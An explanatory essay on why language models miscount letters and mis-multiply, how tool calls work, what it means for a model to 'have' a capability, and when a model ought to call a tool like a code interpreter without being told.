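# Should a capable AI model recognise its own limits and use tools without being told?

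## Why do models that can write a program fail at tasks a short program would solve?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it predicts well what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Many of these models are also good programmers, and developers now routinely connect them to *tools*, which are outside programs a model can call while it works on an answer. Examples include a calculator, a search engine, and a code interpreter, which runs code and returns the output. A model with a code interpreter can answer many questions either directly or by writing a short program that computes the answer. The two methods sometimes give different answers, and models do not always choose the better one.

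The best-known case is counting the three r's in "strawberry", which Python can do with `"strawberry".count("r")`. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, reprints an exchange from August 2024 in which ChatGPT says there are two. The user spells out the word and counts the r's, and ChatGPT replies that this is a clever way of splitting up the word but that there are still just two. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) shows GPT-4o miscounting the r's in text but counting them correctly when the prompt asked for code.

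Chen and colleagues found a similar result with multiplication. They connected GPT-4o to a code interpreter and asked it to multiply increasingly large numbers, without hinting at whether to use code. It correctly answered the small problems in text and the very large ones with code. The errors came on mid-sized problems, which it often still answered in text, so it failed on problems easier than others it had solved.

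### Tokens and letters

A model receives text as numbers rather than letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and turns each token into a number. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, makes common strings into single tokens. GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", according to Rabe, Clymo and Dong in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), and a capital letter or a bracket in front can change the split. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's, so the model has to learn this from its training text, separately for each token.

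Tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, though people often present it that way. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens, which for "strawberry" is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Since the set of tokens is finite, a model could in principle store the count for each one and add. *CharBench* (2025) found that success at counting depended more on how many times the letter occurs in the word than on how the word splits into tokens. Rabe and colleagues built the spelling of each token into a small model's input, and its share of correct counts rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. The hidden spelling therefore does matter, but even with the letters supplied, the model got nearly three words in four wrong. The ChatGPT user who spelled out "strawberry" also got a wrong answer. The remaining difficulty is the counting itself, a small calculation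 that the model has to carry out, and it has the same difficulty with long multiplication.

### A fixed number of steps per token

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. To produce one token, the model passes the text so far through the stack once. A model with *L* layers performs *L* successive operations for each token, whether that token is the next word of a greeting or the first digit of a long product. If a calculation needs more successive operations than that, the model cannot complete it in one pass, however much arithmetic it has learned.

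*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that multiplied single digits correctly, kept track of the zeros, and added two numbers almost without error. But it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, where its training format required it to add as many as nine terms in one go. The paper attributes this failure to the nine-term sum being too deep for six layers. Large models have more layers, which raises this limit but does not remove it.

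Long multiplication is also awkward for a model because carries run from right to left, while the model writes from left to right, as Ni (2026) describes in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*. If the model answers at once, it must write the leading digits before the digits they depend on. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, told to reply with only an integer, gave 127 × 82 as 10,314. The right answer is 10,414. Working by hand, one could add 127 × 80 = 10,160 and 127 × 2 = 254, carrying a 1 from the tens to the hundreds. Omitting that carry gives 10,314. We don't know whether GPT-5.2 went wrong in this way, but the size of the error is typical of a calculation that is nearly right. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) put 16,991 products to five small models, limiting output to ten tokens. The models got between 25% and 61% right, and the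 wrong answers of one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only about 1% on average.

Without a tool, a model can work around this by writing out the steps before its answer. Researchers call this intermediate text a *chain of thought*. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so later passes can use the partial results already written. With *k* tokens of working, the calculation can go through the stack about *k* times, which allows roughly *k* × *L* successive operations instead of *L*. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks multiplication into such steps: multiply one digit by another, add the carry, extract a digit, and place it to the left of the result so far. Each step is small enough for a model to learn by itself.

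Writing out the steps helps a great deal but uses far more tokens. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested GPT-5 on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. On its minimal reasoning setting, it used about 21 tokens per problem and got 14.2% of products exactly right. On the maximal setting, it got 97.8% right and used an average of 8,749 tokens per multiplication. (The prompt forbade tools, but the researchers could not see inside OpenAI's service, so they treat the scores as upper bounds.) Ni found that extended reasoning raised Gemini 3's accuracy on number tasks with longer inputs from 63.4% to 85.0%, using 21 times the tokens. On shorter inputs, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4%.

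Every written step is one more prediction that can go wrong, which helps explain that fall. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows the small model Qwen3-8B working out 62 × 79 by long multiplication. It gets both partial products right, 558 and 4,340, but gives their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898, although the addition involves no carrying.

### How newer models do without tools

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer figures for multiplication are available from July 2026. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave thirteen models 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers, with ten solved examples and an instruction to reply with only the number. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right and the open model Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 65.7% and GPT-5.2 got 33.2%. The figures for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 may be somewhat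 too high, because the researchers could not fully stop these models from writing out steps and discarded the answers that included them, which can leave easier problems over-represented. Even so, the best models in the test can now multiply four-digit numbers in a single step almost every time, a task that once looked hopeless. Baherwani and colleagues say that frontier models cannot multiply five-digit numbers without a chain of thought.

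The recent evidence on letter counting is much thinner. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry". A journalist tested this on GPT-5.5 for TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass...* (2026). It answered correctly for "strawberry" but counted two r's in "cranberry", which has three. This was one informal try, so it gives no error rate, and the article does not record whether ChatGPT had a code tool available, so it is not a clean test of the model alone. It does suggest that a model can get "strawberry" right and still fail on similar words. Models released since the spring of 2026 may well do better on both tasks.

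### One tool call, step by step

A model cannot run anything by itself. It only produces tokens, and the rest is the work of the *harness*, the software around the model that feeds it input, keeps its memory and runs its tool calls. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, describe a tool as a name, a description, a list of parameters (the blanks that a caller has to fill in) and a function that does the work. The model gets the name, description and parameters as text. The function stays with the harness. For 127 × 82, a call to a code interpreter goes like this:

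1. The harness places the user's question in the model's input, along with the text about the tool: that it is called `python`, say, that it runs Python code and returns whatever the code prints, and that it needs one parameter, the code.
2. The model produces tokens that name the tool and fill in the parameter with `print(127 * 82)`.
3. The harness recognises these tokens as a call and runs the code.
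4. The harness adds the output, 10414, to the model's input.
5. The model continues from this longer input. It can write the answer for the user or make another call.

Almost all the difficulty of the problem has gone. In step 2 the model has to copy two numbers and choose an operation, and there is no carry anywhere in that. With "strawberry" it copies the word's tokens between quotation marks, and Python, which does work on characters, counts the r's. The model need not know how "berry" is spelled. This is the main reason why a model can write a program for a task at which it fails in text: stating a procedure can take far fewer successive operations than carrying it out. (It does not always work out so well, since for some tasks the correct program is itself hard to write.)

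The model itself, not a separate component, decides at step 2 whether to call the tool. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some tokens open a tool call while others begin a direct answer. Hallinan and colleagues write the output as a sample *s* from a distribution *P*(*s* | *q*, *T*), where *q* is the question and *T* is the set of tool descriptions. The call and the direct answer are competing outcomes in that distribution. The model can first weigh the two options in a chain of thought, but it must still generate one or the other. An ordinary harness does not check whether the question needed a calculator. If the model starts its answer with "10,3", the harness passes the wrong answer to the user without running the interpreter. *Unprompted tool use* means that the model calls an available tool when nothing in the request tells it to.

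### What a wrong answer can mean

When a model gets such a question wrong, it may simply lack the skill. That seems true of small models counting letters in text. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word. But GPT-4o was unreliable at counting r's in text and able to write a program that counts them, so whether it "could" count them depends on whether using a program qualifies. One can test this by giving a model the tool and telling it to use it. If it still fails, it can't do the task with the tool either.

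If it succeeds, the problem was its choice of method, and the model may not know that it needs help. "Know" here need only mean that something in the model, such as the confidence it reports or a pattern in its internal states, separates the questions it will get wrong from those it will get right. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's errors on mid-sized multiplication problems to this lack of knowledge and call the model overconfident. But their evidence is the pattern of GPT-4o's choices, which would be the same if it detected the difficulty and still answered directly.

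That would be a different fault, in which the model recognises that it needs a tool but does not use it. Researchers call this a *knowing-doing gap*. Sato notes that in a long task a model may skip an available calculator to make fewer tool calls and keep its input short. Better information about its own limits would not help such a model much, but it might be all an overconfident model needs. To tell the two faults apart, an experimenter has to measure what the model recognises separately from what it does.

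Finally, the test or the user may have ruled the tool out. Most of the figures above come from tests of this kind. Kreitner and colleagues forbade calculators, Python and Wolfram Alpha by name, and Sato left tools out on purpose to measure the model alone. Sato also contrasts GPT-5.2's error on 127 × 82 with its ability to write complex fluid-dynamics code, but the model could not run code in that test. Its answer is therefore evidence about its single-step arithmetic, but not about whether it would have used a calculator if it had one. In the "strawberry" exchange of 2024, ChatGPT stuck to its answer after the user asked whether it was sure. That is consistent with a model that does not notice its error, but the transcript does not show whether it had access to a code interpreter.

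## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

Whether GPT-4o "could" count the r's in "strawberry" depends partly on what "could" means. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, quotes the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that "he can" sometimes means only that a person has an ability, sometimes only that he has the opportunity, and sometimes both. Kittle gives the example of Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns in a lake. Ben has the ability to swim to the child but not the opportunity. The distinction is harder to apply to a language model, because people disagree about which limits belong to the model and which belong to its circumstances.

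### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system can do from what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction into linguistics in 1965, under the names *competence* and *performance*. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" by accident, or get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses. Firestone (2020) explains in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that such a speaker knows the grammar but has limited memory and attention. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, doesn't know the language.

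We can tell these cases apart by removing the obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but a test that doesn't depend on their clumsy hands suggests that they do. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, apparently because they expected the floating object to fall. The same approach can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

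Success can also mislead. A student who cheats can pass a test without being competent, and a competent student who panics can fail it. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use this example in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* to argue that AI researchers are wary of inferring competence from a model's successes but take its failures at face value. To avoid saying what a model "knows", they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under fair testing conditions. In an earlier version of the article, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) wrote "ideal conditions". The change matters for tools because ideal conditions might include any help one can think of. Under fair conditions, nothing irrelevant gets in the way, and someone has to decide what is irrelevant for each task.

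AI researchers mostly speak of *capability* rather than competence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) equates the two, describing competence as having a capability and performance as successfully manifesting it. In practice, a capability is what a model would reliably do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so in a given test. Searching for those conditions through prompts, tools, training or computing time is called *elicitation*. Nearly all the disagreement is about which conditions count as suitable.

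### What can hide a capability

Millière and Rathkopf describe three factors that can make a capable model fail. One is an extra task demand, meaning something a test requires besides the skill it is meant to measure. Their example comes from Hu and Frank, who tested in 2024 whether models are sensitive to grammar. Asking a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence requires it to judge sentences as well as be sensitive to grammar. Hu and Frank therefore also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, and this often produced better results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model that can't answer a question about false beliefs in the required format may still give the right continuation a higher probability.

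A model can also have too little computation at test time. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal steps before it writes anything. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps, "but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Only the amount of computation had changed. Similarly, GPT-5 multiplied far better on its maximal reasoning setting than on its minimal one.

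The remaining factor is interference between mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method for these sums, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with its results on new ones until further training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf argue that such a network isn't just unreliable, because researchers can isolate the working mechanism from the one that disturbs it. That is a fair argument about a small network that researchers have analysed in detail, but blaming interference for the failures of a large commercial model would be little more than a guess when outsiders can't inspect its internals.

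It is often unclear whether a demand is extra, as a dispute about letter-string analogies shows. In one such puzzle, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver has to say what i j k l becomes. Most people answer i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most of these puzzles. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and three GPT models the same kinds of puzzle, but with up to 20 letters of the alphabet out of order. People still did well on the simple ones, but the models got much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models often lack the robustness of human analogy-making.

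Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already replied to an earlier round of this criticism. They argued that using a scrambled alphabet requires working out the position of each letter, and that language models are bad at counting. When they gave GPT-4 a code interpreter, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. It used the code to look up letter positions without being told to, so this is also an early example of unprompted tool use.

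But GPT-4 with code could also reason at length before answering, while GPT-4 without code had to give only its answer, so the improvement could have come from the interpreter, the chain of thought, or both. Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether their models could name the letter before or after a given one in the scrambled alphabet, and they mostly could. This is some evidence against the counting explanation, at least for puzzles that need only a neighbouring letter. Neither team tested reasoning models, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

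Webb and colleagues may be right that counting is incidental to a test of analogy, but that defence cannot excuse GPT-4o's miscount in "strawberry", where counting is the ability being tested. Any excuse must be something else, such as the hidden spelling, the lack of working space or the missing tool. Before claiming that one of these obstacles hid a capability, one has to specify which capability is meant.

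### Four attempts at a definition

Philosophers of AI have tried to turn this into a definition that an evaluator could apply. One proposal, the *conditional analysis of model abilities*, is easiest to follow by starting with a definition that is too simple and repairing it step by step.

1. **The naive test.** Ask the model for 127 × 82. If it answers 10,414 it can multiply, and otherwise it can't. But a program that produces tokens at random would pass once in a while, and a good multiplier might fail because of one badly worded prompt.

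2. **The orthodox analysis.** A model can do a task if there is at least one set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the whole range of questions. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the room for a chain of thought. This is roughly how AI researchers already talk. By this standard GPT-5 can multiply, whatever it scores on its minimal setting. The same idea appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) as the modal analysis, on which to be able to do something is for it to be possible in some restricted sense.

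3. **The coincidence objection.** A model may succeed reliably without doing the task. Suppose that all the products in a benchmark leaked into its training data. It would get them right by recall, and would fail on new ones. Or suppose the prompt says "Reply 10,414 to everything" and then asks for 127 × 82. The answer is right, but the model has only followed an order.

4. **The conditional analysis.** There must be background conditions under which the following reliably holds: *if the model tries to do the task, it succeeds*. The obedient answer of 10,414 no longer counts in the model's favour, because the model was not trying to multiply.

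Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, argues that someone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it, even if they succeeded by luck. In the paper's example, a small child, Susie, hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. The chance that she will be able to hit it with a throw at three o'clock seems to be 0.1%, the same as the chance that she will hit it, and Mandelkern takes this as evidence for the view. But the argument concerns a single throw. Mandelkern agrees that one lucky hit doesn't show that Susie can hit bullseyes in general. Claims about what models can do are nearly always general, so the coincidence objection still applies to them.

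### Trying without intentions

The conditional analysis uses "tries" in a sense that doesn't require intentions, which a language model may not have. A model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. An evaluator can check this by making two kinds of change to the question. Changes that matter to the task should change the output, and other changes should not. If a model is multiplying, replacing 82 with 83 should change its answer, but replacing the × sign with "times" should not. A model told to say 10,414 fails the first check, and one that picks numbers at random fails the second.

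An output can be incorrect and still count as an attempt. GPT-5.2's answer of 10,314 could count as a failed attempt at multiplication if it changed when the numbers changed and stayed the same when the question was reworded. The evaluator discards every output that fails these checks and counts the successes among the rest.

This check works well for the coincidences it was designed to catch, but ordinary errors can make it overstate a model's ability. A model might get half of its products right and narrowly miss the others. Rewording a question will usually leave a correct answer unchanged, but it may well turn a near miss into a different near miss, and the evaluator then has to discard the original answer as not an attempt. Most of the remaining answers are correct, so a mediocre multiplier looks excellent. Defenders of the analysis advise caution when a model "tries" on only a few questions,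 but they set no limit on how many answers an evaluator may discard. A looser check, which required only that the answer stay close to the true product, would keep the near misses.

Some tasks, such as translation, also have no harmless rewording, because almost any change to the input changes the correct output. And two processes that always give the same outputs will pass or fail the same tests, so an evaluator has to look inside the model to tell which one it uses.

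For tool use, the most important objection to defining ability as succeeding if one tries is Keith Lehrer's, from 1968. He described a person who is offered a bowl of red sweets but has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. The person would take a sweet if they tried, but they are not able to take one because they cannot bring themselves to choose to. The equivalent for a model would be training so thorough that no prompt gets it to write hate speech. The model might succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can write hate speech.

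Mandelkern and colleagues proposed a repair in 2017, which requires that the person have some *practically available* action that would lead to success if they tried it. One objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that availability is itself a kind of ability, so the definition leaves part of ability unexplained. Kittle argues that the repair is still open to Lehrer's objection. Availability is easier to measure in language models than in people. An action is available to a model to the extent that the model gives probability to the strings of tokens that would carry it out. A tool call is such a string, so anyone with access to the model's probabilities could estimate how available it is. But the probability varies with the prompt, and nobody has said whether a call with a probability of one in ten thousand counts as available.

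### Where the model ends

A definition of what "the model" can do also has to specify what the model is. The conditional analysis counts only the trained network as the model and treats the prompt, the method of picking tokens and the rest of the harness as background conditions. This follows a general rule that whatever evaluators hold fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model, and whatever they vary is a condition. Defenders of the analysis accept that this division is largely a matter of convention.

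Suppose a company sells an assistant with a code interpreter permanently attached, and everyone tests it that way. The interpreter is then part of the system being tested, and the assistant does long multiplication as well as it uses the interpreter. Now suppose researchers test the same network both with and without an interpreter. The interpreter is then a background condition, and the system being tested is only the network. If the network uses an interpreter well, it still counts as able to multiply, even while it runs without one. This is because the definition requires only that *some* suitable set of conditions exists, and a set that includes an interpreter does exist.

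The rewording checks give a reason to credit a model for an answer it gets with an interpreter but not for one it copies from the prompt. If the prompt contains "10,414", a model that copies it will still output 10,414 when the 82 in the question becomes 83. A model with an interpreter writes a new call for the new numbers, and the answer changes accordingly. The interpreter does the arithmetic, but the result still depends on whether the model understood the question.

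What a model can do in general may also differ from what it can do in a particular deployment, where the developer has already fixed most of the conditions. A perfect content filter, for example, would stop a chatbot from giving out harmful text, although the network behind the filter could still write it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction using a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve right now. Both kinds of ability are legitimate to measure, and a benchmark's rules about harnesses determine which one it measures.

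### Three models and one multiplication

Three hypothetical models are alike in most respects. Each gets most products of nine-digit numbers wrong when it answers in text, but writes a correct one-line program when a user asks for one. Model A has no interpreter. Model B has one but never calls it, whatever the prompt. Model C has one and calls it only when the user says to. Which of them can give the right product of two nine-digit numbers?

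| Standard | A: no interpreter | B: never calls it | C: calls it when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive test with a plain question | No | No | No |
| Orthodox analysis: some conditions exist in which it reliably succeeds | Yes, if testers may add an interpreter and A would use it | No, unless the harness runs any program B writes | Yes |
| Conditional analysis: it succeeds if it tries | Same as above | No if the task is to multiply, yes if the task is to multiply by calling the tool | Yes |
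| Conditional analysis with available actions only | Unknown until someone connects A to an interpreter | No | Yes |
| Millière and Rathkopf: capacity under fair conditions | Depends on whether an interpreter is fair help | Unknown without evidence from inside the model | Yes, if the instruction is fair help |

C is the easy case. Everything except the naive test credits it with the capability, because an instruction to use the interpreter is an ordinary background condition. (Whether such instructions reveal an ability or create one is a question for experiments.)

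For A, the answer depends on where we draw the boundary. Millière and Rathkopf mention that a subject may fail because it lacks an "enabler", something it relies on, and an interpreter could be one for A. But the comparison with the tennis player is too generous to A, because she has hit thousands of serves and A may never have made a tool call. Once connected to an interpreter, A might behave like C or like B. Its correct one-line programs are encouraging but don't settle which. The claim that A can multiply with a tool is a prediction, which we can test by connecting the tool.

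The accounts disagree most about B. Its direct answers count as attempts to multiply and are mostly wrong, so on the plain conditional analysis B can't multiply. But the same analysis gives the opposite verdict if the task is described as *multiplying by calling the interpreter*. B never attempts that, but it writes correct programs, so it would presumably succeed if it tried. It would then have a capability that no prompt can bring out, much as Lehrer's character could supposedly take a red sweet. Requiring the action to be available avoids this odd result, because B assigns almost no probability to calling the interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf could still suspect that a habit of answering directly interferes with a working mechanism for calling the tool, but someone would have to find that mechanism inside the model.

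An engineer could also reverse the verdict on B without modifying the network. If the harness ran every program in B's output, whether or not B marked it as a tool call, a user could ask for a program and get the right product. B would then count as able to multiply under the orthodox analysis. That seems right if we are asking what a developer could get out of B, but wrong if we are asking what B will do for a user who types in two numbers.

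*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) offers terms for that second question. It distinguishes capabilities from *propensities*, which are systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. More capability never lowers the probability of success. The standard formula for that probability is σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *θ* is the model's capability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little, so the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*)), and rescales the result to peak at 1. Here *θ* is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only if it lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*.

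One of the four propensities they measured is the tendency to make claims about things one doesn't know. They found that capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone. They did not study tool calls, but the formula applies to them too. A model that is too ready to answer directly will get long multiplications wrong, and one that is too reluctant will run Python to add 2 + 2. On this view, C has the capability but the wrong propensity.

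So far, C's task has been to get the product right. Suppose the task is instead to recognise when a product is too hard to do in text, and to call the interpreter for that reason. The instruction "use Python" can't then count as a background condition, because it supplies the decision being tested, as a planted answer would. C also fails both checks for trying to do this task. If its calls were aimed at handling difficulty, C would make them when the numbers got longer, whether or not the user mentioned Python. In fact, C uses the same method for 12 × 3 and a nine-digit product, and changes it only when the user tells it to. Its calls are evidence that it can follow an instruction and write a correct program, but not that it can tell when it needs one.

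## When should a model use a tool without being told?

Model C gets nine-digit products right when the user says "use Python" and wrong when the user doesn't. Many people feel that a really capable model wouldn't need telling. Spelled out, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A capable agent knows which tasks it is likely to get wrong.
2. An agent that knows this uses a better method if it has one.
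3. The model had a better method, namely a tool, and had permission to use it.
4. The model answered without the tool, so it lacks a capability.

### Skill without self-knowledge

A language model could be very good at a task, such as mathematics, and still be poor at predicting where it will make mistakes. A pocket calculator multiplies perfectly but has no estimate of its own accuracy. A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote before it existed, and none of that text records how often that model gets a four-digit product right.

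Choosing a tool takes only rough self-knowledge. This is a better reply than defining "capable" to include self-knowledge, which would make the premise true by definition. A model can treat long products as risky without knowing its exact success rate on nine-digit ones, and there are plenty of published warnings that language models are bad at them. Such warnings go out of date, though. GPT-5.5 gets almost all four-digit products right in a single step, so if it judged its limits from articles about GPT-4o, it would call the interpreter more often than it needed to.

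### Knowing and not acting

Some people know that they are likely to fail and still don't use the help in front of them. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Redshaw and colleagues with children aged about 7 to 13. The children played a tablet game in which they had to remember either one instruction or three, and they could set themselves reminders. Children under nine correctly predicted that they would forget more with three instructions, but they set reminders no more often than they did with one. Children aged 11 and over set far more reminders with three instructions than with one.

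A defender of the argument can reply that the younger children have the knowledge but lack the control to act on it, and that a model with a knowing-doing gap would have the same fault. That seems right, but it weakens the conclusion. A model that doesn't use a tool may lack either self-knowledge or control, and we can't tell which from the argument.

An agent should use a better method only when the improvement is worth the extra effort or expense. A calculator is slightly more reliable than a person at adding 2 + 2, but nobody thinks less of a person who does it in their head.

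### Whether the tool was really on offer

In several well-known failures, such as Sato's multiplication test and the "strawberry" exchange, the model either lacked the relevant tool or is not known to have had it. Similarly, the remark that a person would write a program to solve a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a fair criticism of a model only if the model could have run one.

Permission to use a tool is harder to establish than access to it. A model could reasonably read "reply with only an integer" as a request for mental arithmetic. A tester can fix this by stating, before every question, that the model may use any of the listed tools. Because the statement is always the same, it doesn't reveal which questions need a tool. It may still make the model call tools more often overall, so the tester should check whether the model calls them on the hard questions, rather than just count the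 calls. A single direct answer is weak evidence that the model doesn't recognise when it needs a tool, because it might call the tool on the next try.

### When a call is worth its cost

Let *V* be the value of a right answer, *p* the probability that the model is right without the tool, *t* the probability that it is right with the tool, and *c* the cost of the call. A wrong answer is worth nothing. On average, then, a direct answer earns *pV* and a call earns *tV* − *c*. The model should call the tool when

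*V*(*t* − *p*) > *c*,

that is, when the value of a right answer times the gain in the probability of success exceeds the cost of the call.

Suppose that *V* = 1, *c* = 0.05 and *t* = 0.98. A call then earns 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, whatever the model's unaided ability, so the model should call whenever *p* is below 0.93. The model has to act on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong:

| True *p* | Model's estimate of *p* | Choice | Average earned | Best possible | Loss |
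|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | Calls | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Answers directly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | Answers directly | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | Calls | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | Calls | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The overconfident model, which estimates its chance of being right at 0.96 when it is really 0.70, loses 0.23 per question by not using the tool. Over a thousand questions it gives 280 more wrong answers than it would with the tool, and the calls it avoids are worth only 50 right answers. An estimate of 0.85 would also be too high, but it would do no harm, because it and the true figure are both below 0.93 and the model would still use the tool. Underconfidence does little harm in this example, since a needless call loses at most 0.07.

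The model needs self-knowledge only to estimate *p*. The value of *t* depends mostly on the tool (and partly on whether the model writes the right program), while *V* and *c* depend on the user and the situation. If a right answer is worth only 0.1, the threshold drops from 0.93 to 0.48, and a model with an unaided success rate of 0.70 should answer directly. If a right answer is worth 10, the threshold rises to 0.975, and a model with a rate of 0.95 should call the tool. If a wrong answer also does harm of size *L*, *V* + *L* replaces *V* in the rule, which strengthens the case for calling.

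So testers often can't say that a direct answer was a mistake if they never told the model what answers and calls are worth. Extreme cases are still clear. Model C gets most nine-digit products wrong unaided, and one line of Python takes almost no time or compute, so under almost any assumption about *V* it should call the interpreter.

A tool can also make a model's answers worse. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) puts questions that a model answers correctly without tools and incorrectly with them in a separate class. For these questions *t* is lower than *p*, so the model shouldn't call the tool even if the call is free. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), most methods use the model's uncertainty to decide whether to call a tool but have no way of handling errors in what the tool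 returns.

Real agents usually have more than two options. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) consider agents that can act, gather more information or hand the decision to a human, and they count irreversible errors as well as ordinary downsides. They ran every legal action at 1,036 decision points from ToolSandbox, a test environment for tool-using agents, producing 3,115 outcomes. These show what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, which an ordinary log doesn't record. Without any change to the agent itself, a controller trained on these outcomes made better choices than decision rules adapted from two earlier systems.

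### Only when necessary?

Some researchers think that a tool call can be wrong even when its benefit justifies the resources it uses. In *Position*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should call external tools only when this is *epistemically necessary*, meaning that the agent can't reliably complete the task by reasoning over what it already has. The line between the tasks an agent can do alone and those that need outside help is its *knowledge boundary*, which differs from model to model. An agent can't observe this boundary directly, so it estimates its chance of succeeding without tools. If the estimate is at least a threshold, α, it keeps reasoning, and otherwise it calls a tool.

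This looks like the rule above with α set to *t* − *c*/*V*, or 0.93 in the example, but the justification is different. Wang and colleagues leave α to the designer and say the threshold is not meant to minimise cost. In their view, a tool only moves a task's difficulty elsewhere, and an agent that delegates what it could have worked out itself will not get better at it. They therefore count an agent that makes unnecessary calls as miscalibrated even if all its answers are correct.

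The claim about stagnation is the most distinctive part of the paper and the easiest to doubt. A deployed model doesn't normally learn from the questions it answers, so using a calculator doesn't deprive it of practice. The claim is more plausible during training, but the paper's argument for it is based on definitions rather than an experiment. A developer also may not care if a model never improves at nine-digit multiplication.

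The threshold also leaves out the cost of reasoning. On its maximal setting, GPT-5 gets well over 93% of products right without tools, but it writes thousands of tokens for each one. If α is 0.93, the interpreter counts as unnecessary, even though a one-line program would use far fewer tokens and probably be more accurate. Wang and colleagues warn against overthinking, but their formula compares only chances of success. The cost-based rule can cover this case if *c* is the cost of the call minus the cost of the reasoning it replaces. Here *c* would be negative, which favours calling the tool even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

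*Before Agents Decide* (2026) gives a different reason for acting early. A person solving a Rubik's Cube may turn the whole cube to look at a hidden face, which makes the next move easier to judge without solving any of the puzzle. An agent that sees one face at a time can't work out the others by reasoning, so Wang and colleagues would agree that it has to act. But people also lay alternatives side by side to make them easier to compare, even though this reveals nothing new. A strict test of necessity would rule this out for any agent that could manage without it. The paper advises agents to ask whether their evidence is ready for the decision and, if not, to acquire, transform or probe it.

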